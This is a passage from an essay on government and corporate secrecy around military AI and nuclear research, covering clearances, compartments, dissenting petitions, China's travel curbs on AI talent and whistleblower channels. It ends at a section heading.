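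An official called an adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance, using 13 guidelines on subjects such as money, foreign influence and criminal conduct. The questions are intrusive because personal problems such as debt can lead people to sell secrets. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with large debts, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He betrayed many of the agency's sources, and the Soviets executed several of them. He passed two polygraph tests while he was spying.

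Any remaining doubt counts against the researcher, so the official does not have to prove that she is dangerous. If she is refused a clearance, she can usually see the reasons and answer them, and a contractor's employee can ask for a hearing. But courts seldom interfere. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the board that hears civil servants' appeals may not review the merits of a refusal.

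Foreign citizens generally cannot get a clearance. An agency can give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to some secrets, but this is unusual. Export law lets an engineer with a green card read controlled chip instructions, but she would have to leave the room when her colleagues discussed classified work. A professor normally chooses her own collaborators, but if her project becomes secret, she may lose some of the best ones, and she cannot overrule the official who keeps them out.

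### A lifelong promise

A researcher signs a nondisclosure agreement before seeing any classified information, and it binds her for life unless the government releases her from it. People who handle the most sensitive intelligence also promise to submit any related writing for prepublication review, even after they leave. They are bound by the result of that review, whereas the cryptographers of 1981 were free to ignore the NSA's advice about a paper.

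Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to show the agency his writing before publication, but in 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. In 1980 the Supreme Court nevertheless made him hand over his earnings from it, because he had denied the agency the chance to check it for secrets.

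The government argues, reasonably, that a former employee may not know which harmless-looking detail would help a foreign intelligence service, so she should not be the only judge of what is safe to publish. But a reviewer is probably more likely to get into trouble for letting a damaging passage through than for taking six months over a harmless paper. Five former officials challenged the review system over its delays and vague standards, but a federal appeals court upheld the system in 2021.

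Suppose a researcher returns to a university after three years of secret work. She cannot list her best results when she applies for jobs. If she has an idea for training models more cheaply, she may have to ask her old agency whether it came from her secret work. Her reputation now depends partly on officials who decide whether other scientists can read her papers.

The need-to-know rule also affects a researcher while she is still employed. She may suspect that another team has already solved her problem but be unable to look at its work. Because her access depends on her assigned task, whoever defines that task also decides which questions she can ask.

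### How Groves divided the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves took charge of the American atomic bomb project in September 1942. He put its main parts in different places. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and most did not know what they were making.

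Young women operated many of the machines at Oak Ridge, keeping needles on dials within set limits without knowing that they were separating uranium. Their ignorance did little harm to production in this kind of work. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, recalled that they produced more than the scientists who had developed the machines, because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small variations.

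Groves called compartments "the very heart of security". Under his strict need-to-know rule, a spy in one part of the project could betray only that part. He also thought the rule made scientists "stick to their knitting", since physicists who knew about every interesting problem would want to work on all of them. The rule made Groves more powerful, because few others could see how the parts fitted together. He also controlled the official route for objections, including the scientists' petitions of 1945.

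The scientists at Los Alamos had good reason to resist compartmentalization. A chemist purifying plutonium needed to know why the physicists worried about traces of light elements, which could release stray neutrons and set the bomb off too early. If she knew only the purity target, she could not suggest changes to the bomb's design that might make it easier to meet.

Groves had first planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that military discipline would ruin the research, and the laboratory stayed civilian. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, then set up a weekly meeting where scientific staff heard about problems across the laboratory. Groves disliked the meeting but accepted it. In return the scientists put up with a fence, censored mail and limits on travel, so the laboratory became one large compartment whose members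 could talk to one another fairly freely.

Edward Condon, the associate director, resigned in spring 1943 after about six weeks. Groves had reprimanded Oppenheimer for discussing the project with Arthur Compton, who ran its Chicago laboratory, and Condon thought such rules would make the work impossible.

Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described two occasions when compartments caused problems. In the first, workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction, because nobody had told them that water makes such a reaction easier. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger, and the plant changed its procedures. In the second, a group of young soldiers did calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. Feynman recalled that after he got permission to tell them,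 they solved nine problems in three months, compared with three in the previous nine months.

Feynman told these stories decades later, and the soldiers also found better ways to use the machines, so his figures do not measure precisely how much compartments slowed the work. But taken together, the accounts from Oak Ridge and Los Alamos show that compartments did little harm where workers repeated a known procedure, and much more where people had to discover how one part of a problem affected another. AI research mostly requires this kind of discovery. An engineer who sees a model behave strangely may need to know about its data, its training and the safeguards another team added.

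### Oppenheimer's clearance

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The members doubted that the existing design would work, and they objected to a weapon that could kill so many civilians. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead.

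In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. In December Nichols, now the commission's general manager, sent Oppenheimer 24 charges. Almost all concerned his left-wing friends and relatives and his dealings with security officers, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

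The most damaging charge was that Oppenheimer had lied to security officers. In early 1943 his friend Haakon Chevalier had told him about a man who could pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part, but he waited months before reporting it, and then invented details to hide Chevalier's role. An official could reasonably think that a man who had done this should not decide for himself which security rules to follow. Oppenheimer had also stayed in touch with Chevalier and visited him in Paris in 1953.

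A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The members agreed that he was loyal and good at keeping secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority criticised his disregard for security rules and called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". On 29 June the commission voted four to one against him. The main opinion cited his associations and defects in his character, and denied that his advice on the bomb had counted against him.

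Officials had known most of the facts for years, and the Atomic Energy Commission had reviewed them when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. The main change since then was his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The commission could have stopped consulting him without calling him a security risk, since his contract was due to expire the day after the vote. Rabi made this point at the hearing: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period."

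The hearing was also unfair. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's phone and passed information about his talks with his lawyers to Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, who wanted Oppenheimer removed. The commission's lawyer could read the secret files, but Oppenheimer's lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. The lead lawyer had first chosen not to apply for one, then applied too late. The agency that makes the accusation in a clearance dispute can also control how much of the evidence the defence sees.

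On 16 December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, because the commission had broken its own rules. The annulment did not settle whether a fair board would have cleared him, and some of the officials' doubts about his honesty were justified. But the case gave later advisers a reason to be careful about disagreeing, because officials had used his unwelcome opinion as evidence in a security inquiry.

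### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came from China to the United States in 1935, studied at MIT and Caltech, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He held a clearance during the war, and in 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers. He applied for US citizenship in 1949.

In June 1950 FBI agents accused Qian of attending Communist Party meetings in Pasadena in the late 1930s. He admitted going to social gatherings there but denied joining the party. The Army withdrew his clearance, which ended much of his research, and he decided to go back to China. Officials had serious reasons for their fears, since the Communists had won the Chinese civil war the year before, the Korean War began that June, and he knew a great deal about American rockets.

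Officials then disagreed about what to do with him. Customs agents seized his books and papers, and immigration officers locked him up for about two weeks. The government ordered his deportation as a communist but would not let him leave, because it wanted his knowledge to go out of date first. He spent five years confined to the Los Angeles area. In 1955 the United States let him go while negotiating with China over captured Americans.

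Qian became a leader of China's new missile programme. In 1966 China tested a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, who as a senior Navy official had tried to keep Qian in the United States, later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Whether Kimball was right depends on what would have happened otherwise. Qian had family in China and might have returned anyway, and China also got missiles and engineers from the Soviet Union in the 1950s. But historians have found no proof that he spied for anyone. Withdrawing his clearance could protect only secrets he had not yet seen, and it removed his main reason to stay. An official who excludes a foreign scientist should therefore ask where the scientist will work next.

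### Foreign researchers in American AI

A clearance requirement would disrupt AI research much more today. Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, reported that all 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named for Meta's new Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 were immigrants, and that seven were born in China. IFP's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found that 25 of the 42 American companies on a list of leading AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder.

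Meta's 11 recruits are a tiny sample, but Lawfare reports that about 70% of college-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad, and that people without US citizenship earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields.

The best recent survey of AI researchers is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found that 57% had taken their first degrees in China and 13% in the United States. Many of the graduates of Chinese universities work in the United States, where their share of researchers rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

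None of these figures measures how many people at Anthropic or OpenAI could get a clearance. Many immigrants have become citizens and can apply, though relatives in China may count against them. Ma and Yang classify people by where they earned their first degree, so an American whose first degree is from Beijing counts as Chinese. Still, a laboratory that gave only cleared staff access to its best models would probably lose a large part of its research team.

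Before issuing the June 2026 executive order, the administration discussed barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which relays a report by The Information. Companies objected, and the order did not include the ban. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic briefly had much the same effect.

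Such proposals address a real risk, because a foreign government can threaten an employee's family or appeal to her loyalty. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. But citizenship is a crude test, because it would exclude thousands of honest researchers and still admit an American who spies, as Ames did.

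Homeland Security Newswire argues for a published vetting system with stricter checks for more sensitive access. Someone who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of biological weapons may receive controlled information in its answers, so she would need a closer check than someone who designs its menus. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already lets national security agencies help companies with vetting. Such vetting is better than a ban, but if a company comes to rely on the government's opinion of its staff, a researcher could lose her job over an accusation she cannot see, so the system would need a right of reply.

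Foreign staff are vulnerable even without any secrecy rule, because they need the government's permission to stay. In a filing for its planned public share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 people for H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, and Anthropic did not report that this one had happened. Still, a visa holder who criticises the government has more to lose than a colleague who is an American citizen.

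### Compartments inside the companies

AI companies have begun to build compartments of their own. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 24 November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its employees, and says people have applied for jobs there under false identities.

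Company compartments are more flexible than government ones. A manager can admit a foreign engineer in an afternoon, and a contract binds the engineer to secrecy. But she gets no official hearing if the company's investigators decide she is a risk. Managers can also use compartments to keep awkward safety findings from other staff.

### Company engineers at the NSA

TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has placed about six engineers at the NSA to guide the agency's use of Claude Mythos and adapt the model for particular tasks. The newspaper described the work as support for offensive cyber operations. One person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It is unclear whether the engineers helped with live operations. The NSA would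 neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

The NSA gets Anthropic staff who know how the model fails, and Anthropic may learn how to make the model more useful. The agency may also make fewer mistakes with a dangerous tool if the people who built it work on site.

Engineers who work in secret NSA spaces normally need clearances, and they need permission to tell their employer what they see there. If one of them noticed a use of Mythos that Anthropic's usage policy forbids, the managers responsible for the policy might never hear about it.

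The company could reduce this problem by having a few senior managers cleared and agreeing with the NSA in advance on what engineers may report to them. Those managers still could not explain a decision to the rest of the staff. The engineers would also depend on the NSA for access, which may make them slower to complain.

### China's limits on travel

China's government has tried to keep AI knowledge in the country by restricting foreign travel. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the government had begun to require some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. The Straits Times carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long restricted nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies in this way. Officials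 now choose people in private AI firms based on their perceived importance to the country as well as their rank or employer.

Some of these people had previously only had to report their travel plans. In 2025 Chinese officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore, the authorities barred two of its co-founders from leaving China while they investigated the sale, the Financial Times reported. The government later ordered Meta to undo the deal.

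By late September, the approval rule also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg's sources did not know whether this applied to everyone on the list. The industry ministry did not answer questions about either report. Officials may have extended the rule because researchers whose children are at home have a strong reason to return, though no official has said so.

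Other parts of the policy are public. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that since 15 September, Chinese authorities have been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if they endanger "industrial or technological security". People who break the law abroad can face a travel ban of six months to three years after they return. The State Council, China's cabinet, says the rules protect sovereignty, security and development. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, objects that officials can define these offences vaguely and change them easily.

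On 1 December China also began to enforce stricter rules on investment abroad. The rules are partly meant to keep technology and skilled people in fields such as AI and chips from leaving, according to an analysis by the consultancy Eurasia Group cited in Singh's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows*. A founder who wants to follow Manus to Singapore may now need approval for both the trip and the investment.

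Travel limits can stop a person from carrying a training method to a rival, which secrecy agreements cannot do once she has left the country. But travel limits also punish people who have done nothing wrong. Bloomberg noted that ambitious engineers may respond by going abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. The United States similarly held Qian for five years because of what he knew, and he then spent the rest of his career working for China.

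It is too early to measure the effect of the Chinese limits. Ma and Yang found that 69% of researchers with first degrees from China worked there in 2025, up from 57% in 2022, but this increase came before the new rules. They attribute it to China's growing AI industry and tighter American visa policy. Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in America have stayed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced a group of leading Chinese researchers at American institutions and found that 87 still worked at American institutions six years later, 41 of them in companies.

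China also wants to attract foreign AI researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, which have had little success. Travel limits could make recruitment harder, since a scientist considering a job in Beijing will want to know whether she can leave.

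## What researchers can do when they disagree

A researcher who objects to how officials or managers handle her work can complain internally, sign a petition, refuse a task, resign, support a lawsuit or report to an authorised body. She usually stands to lose more from the later steps, though signing a court brief may harm her less than resigning. Secrecy limits what she knows about the problem and whom she may tell.

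### Internal objection and the Franck Report

In June 1945 Arthur Compton briefed staff at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory on the work of the Interim Committee, which was advising President Truman on the bomb. The briefing led to "a flurry of activity", according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Nine days later, seven scientists led by the physicist James Franck finished a report for the government.

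In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating the atomic bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. They feared that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. They also thought secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, perhaps three or four. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

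Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June 1945. Four scientists advising the Interim Committee, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered a demonstration of the atomic bomb but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The committee agreed with them on 21 June.

Officials heard the proposal and rejected it, but the public could not discuss it because the report was secret. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the report, asked the army to declassify it in January 1946, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed a censored version that May. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, shows that some of the cuts were purely political. In 2014 he deciphered a sentence that censors had inked over. It expressed the fear that other nations would see the United States as "a nascent Germany", although he was unsure of the word "nascent".

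In February 2026, more than 100 Google AI employees also objected internally, writing to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask the company to adopt Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder. They knew what to ask for because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had become public, and most of them would not have known there was anything to object to if the talks had stayed secret.

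### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, who had helped write the Franck Report, tried to reach Truman directly in July 1945. The first draft of his petition opposed any use of the bomb at that stage of the war unless Japan had first had a chance to surrender on published terms. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), the final text of 17 July, kept that condition and asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed it, from division directors to research assistants.

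At Oak Ridge, at least 67 more people signed a separate version of the Szilard petition that asked for a demonstration of the atomic bomb. One of them, the microbiologist Howard Gest, later researched the petition's history in the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counts about 150 signatures across all versions.

More people might have signed Szilard's petition if they had known what they were building. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) points out that General Groves had compartmentalized the work, so few workers knew enough to consider signing. At Oak Ridge, military authorities stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it.

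Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the president, but colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July in a sealed envelope and asked that only the person authorised to open Truman's mail open it. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. Groves's office delivered it to the War Department on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. An official there put it in a secret file, and Truman never saw it.

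Nichols told Groves that the scientists' papers generally supported the plan to use the bomb. He cited a poll of Chicago scientists in which 15% wanted the most effective military use and 46% wanted "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. He later added these figures and wrote that 61% favoured military use. Gest instead adds the 46% to those who preferred a demonstration in the United States, and gets 72% for showing the bomb first. The poll did not define a "military demonstration", so neither total is reliable. But Nichols was the one who could describe the poll to his superiors, and the scientists could not correct him.

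When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves had it reclassified as secret. An officer suggested to Szilard that this was because readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. According to Gest, it stayed classified until September 1958, though some accounts say 1961. Nichols also wrote to Szilard after the war to warn him that the Espionage Act still applied and that "loose talk and speculation" had to be controlled.

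Signing the petition carried some risk. Groves was already looking for evidence against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). The army later made lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists do not prove it. The museum found that few signers continued in weapons work, because some could not get a clearance and others objected to it.

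### Project Maven and Google's change of policy

The most successful recent protest began at Google in 2018, when employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. About 4,000 signed a petition against the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

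Other companies took over the work after the victory, so the military continued to use AI to analyse drone footage. Google continued to seek other defence contracts, which its principles allowed. In February 2025, it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its website, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

Employees also had little leverage by then. Current and former staff told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and heavy spending on AI had weakened their position. In 2018 AI engineers were scarce, and Maven was a small contract that Google could give up at little cost. By 2026 Google's competitors were taking the same kind of work.

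### The letters of 2026

By 27 February 2026, the day Trump banned Anthropic's products from federal agencies, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). They asked their leaders to "stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). Nearly 1,000 people eventually signed (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). The letter did not stop OpenAI from making its own agreement with the Pentagon.

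Google employees then objected to all classified work. On 27 April more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). "Classified workloads are by definition opaque," one organiser said. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported that the signers worried about lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and also about other harmful uses they would never hear about.

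Google had proposed contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control. The organisers thought these would be unenforceable, because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders to impose controls on its AI systems. Google signed anyway, and the deal was public by the next day. The contract bars both uses without human oversight, but Google may not "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there.

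Far fewer people signed the letter than the Maven petition, although Google had more than doubled in size. Employees may have feared losing their jobs, or support for defence work may have grown since 2018. A list of signatures doesn't show which explanation is right, because it includes only the people who chose to sign.

Employees got much more support from their managers when they addressed the government. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on 28 July, the day it appeared, and 267 of them, nearly a quarter, were anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that Amodei had signed by the first day.

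The letter's signers wanted a slowdown to be possible if it became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but the letter did not call for an immediate one. They asked for help with "technical and governance tools" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Their reasoning starts from the companies' own belief that they may be close to automating AI research.

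Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, thezvi noted the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. That made signing fairly safe for their staff, but many people still withheld their names.

### Refusing a task

One engineer who refuses a task is easy to replace, but a group with rare skills can delay a project. In 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's computers from outside networks. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported that the company postponed the work. Google later built such a system, and in 2024 the US government approved it for top-secret work, so the refusal delayed the system but did not prevent it.

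Researchers can refuse to build a feature when they know what it is for, but a researcher who improves a model's ability to find software flaws may not know whether the military will use it for defence or attack. Even if she refuses all military work, her employer can put her improvement into a general model and sell that model to the Pentagon.

In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and for an independent ethics body. Nolan reported that members of the Communication Workers Union had voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, which would cover about 1,000 people. Google replied that its wider staff had not voted. British law can force an employer to recognise a union, but normally only for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so the union would still need Google's agreement to negotiate over military contracts.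 The union's campaign also includes "research strikes", in which staff stop working on products such as the Gemini assistant.

### Resignation

A researcher who resigns no longer has to do work she objects to, but she loses her salary, her influence inside the company and often some of her shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's Pentagon agreement. OpenAI kept the agreement but amended its terms on surveillance in early March. The company was also facing public criticism, so nobody can say how much any one resignation mattered.

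A resignation is most useful as a warning to others, but secrecy can hide the reason for it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. He had joined only because he feared a German bomb. Security officers accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. By his own account, he showed that their evidence was false, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going. They heard that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. If they had known his real reason, some might have considered leaving too.

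Companies have also restricted what former employees may say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it and could threaten to cancel shares they had already earned. It dropped this practice after press reports. Researchers who have done classified work remain bound by their agreements with the government, whatever their employer decides.

### Supporting a lawsuit

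In March 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon with an amicus brief. This is a filing by people who are not parties to a case but want to inform the judge. The employees signed in a personal capacity, according to Fortune. Their support was unusual because Anthropic competes with their employers.

The effect is hard to measure, because Judge Lin relied heavily on officials' own posts and memos when she ruled mostly for Anthropic.

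Researchers can explain to a judge how models fail, which officials and lawyers may not know, but they cannot describe a classified use in a public brief. People who want to sue over a secret programme may also be unable to prove that it affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had brought against a surveillance law, because they could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

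### What whistleblower law protects

In 2024 a group of current and former AI employees, mostly from OpenAI, argued that existing whistleblower law was not enough because it mainly protected people who reported crimes and other violations, while many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported their claim that companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns.

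California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Its special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the Act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", they may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

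The Act defines that phrase narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count. This part of SB 53 therefore does not protect an employee who fears that the Pentagon will use a model recklessly but lawfully. It also does not protect a report to a newspaper.

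An employee outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports to the government about suspected violations of law. Federal trade secret law also lets her disclose a company secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer if her only purpose is to report a suspected violation. These laws protect her against her employer, but they do not authorise her to reveal classified information.

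The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would cover far more people. It would protect employees and contractors throughout the industry who report violations of federal law, security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would also stop companies from using contracts to waive these rights. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, and it will lapse if it isn't passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

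#### The channel for classified concerns

An employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who investigates the agency from within. Under a 1998 law, the inspector general generally has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general does not forward the complaint, the person who made it may go to the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow the agency's instructions on protecting secrets.

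An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or a violation of law involving classified information, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. An engineer could therefore report that the NSA was using Claude to spy on Americans illegally. She would have a much weaker claim if she objected that a lawful cyberattack was likely to start a war. A separate law protects employees of Pentagon contractors who report illegality, gross waste or a specific danger to public safety, but it has exceptions for intelligence work.

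| Who is worried, and about what | Lawful route | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A safety tester who thinks a model could help make a biological weapon | State attorney general or a federal authority, under SB 53 | The danger must be catastrophic or the company must have broken the Act |
| A programmer outside the safety team with the same worry | Managers, or the general whistleblower law | She may have no protection if nobody is breaking a law |
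| A cleared engineer who sees illegal surveillance | Inspector general, then the intelligence committees | She cannot freely tell her employer or the public |
| A cleared engineer who thinks a lawful secret operation is reckless | Managers or agency officials | A policy disagreement is not an urgent concern |
| An uncleared researcher who suspects that her model is being misused in secret | A letter to an inspector general or a member of Congress | She has little evidence and may never learn the result |

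A researcher who suspects that a model she helped build is being used dangerously, but who has no security clearance, is in a particularly weak position, because a cleared colleague who confirmed her suspicion could be committing a crime. The people who built the model are often best placed to recognise a dangerous use, but most of them have no clearance.

The official channel can also fail people who are entitled to use it. In 2002 three former NSA officials and a congressional aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about Trailblazer, an expensive system for analysing intercepted communications. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, gave evidence in secret. The inspector general's report supported many of their criticisms, and the NSA abandoned the system in 2006. In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of all five while investigating leaks to the press about a different programme.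 Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents, but in 2011 they dropped those charges and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

Drake had also spoken to a newspaper reporter, so his prosecution was not simply a punishment for using the official channel, but it still gives later witnesses a reason to be afraid. The law now forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected report, but the *Egan* ruling makes it hard to challenge a revocation in court.

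### What researchers think of defence work

Petitions can make the profession seem more hostile to defence work than it is. The best-known surveys are from 2019, before ChatGPT and the disputes of 2026, so they record past opinion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies. Most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and they were more willing to work on projects with a humanitarian purpose.

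Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to work on military logistics. They had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest. The two samples differed, since many of the conference researchers worked outside the United States. Both surveys suggest that a researcher's answer depends on the task, so a company cannot assume that an employee who accepts one defence contract would accept them all.

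### The officials' reply

Officials answer that expert knowledge of a system gives no one the right to set policy, and many scientists have agreed. Franck and his colleagues wrote that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. By Teller's later account, Oppenheimer told him that scientists had "no business to meddle" in political pressure of that kind and knew too little about it. *Chapter XIII. General Summary* of the Smyth Report, the government's 1945 account of the bomb project, called such questions political and social, and said the people should decide them through their representatives.

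The scientists may also lack important intelligence. In July 1945 American officials were reading Japan's secret diplomatic messages, including its attempts to get the Soviet Union to mediate, and had reports of Japanese troops gathering to resist an invasion. Almost none of the petitioners knew this. An AI engineer who objects to a cyber operation today may not know what attack it is meant to prevent.

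This is a good reason for a president to reject scientists' advice, but it doesn't justify keeping the advice from him. The officials who filed Szilard's petition wrote in 1946 that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that scientists had been able to give their views through the Interim Committee's advisers. They were partly right, because Truman later said he had considered a demonstration. But he had not seen how many of the people building the bomb opposed using it without warning, and neither Groves nor his deputy had been elected to make that choice for him.

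The intelligence the scientists lacked could also have strengthened their case. Some historians think the Japanese messages showed that clearer surrender terms, close to what Szilard had asked for, might have ended the war sooner. Others think Japan's leaders were not ready to accept any terms the Allies would offer. The Allies published terms on 26 July but mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor the emperor's future. Without the messages, the petitioners could not argue this point at the time, and the officials who had read them did not have to answer the petitioners.

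## Measured costs and benefits of secrecy

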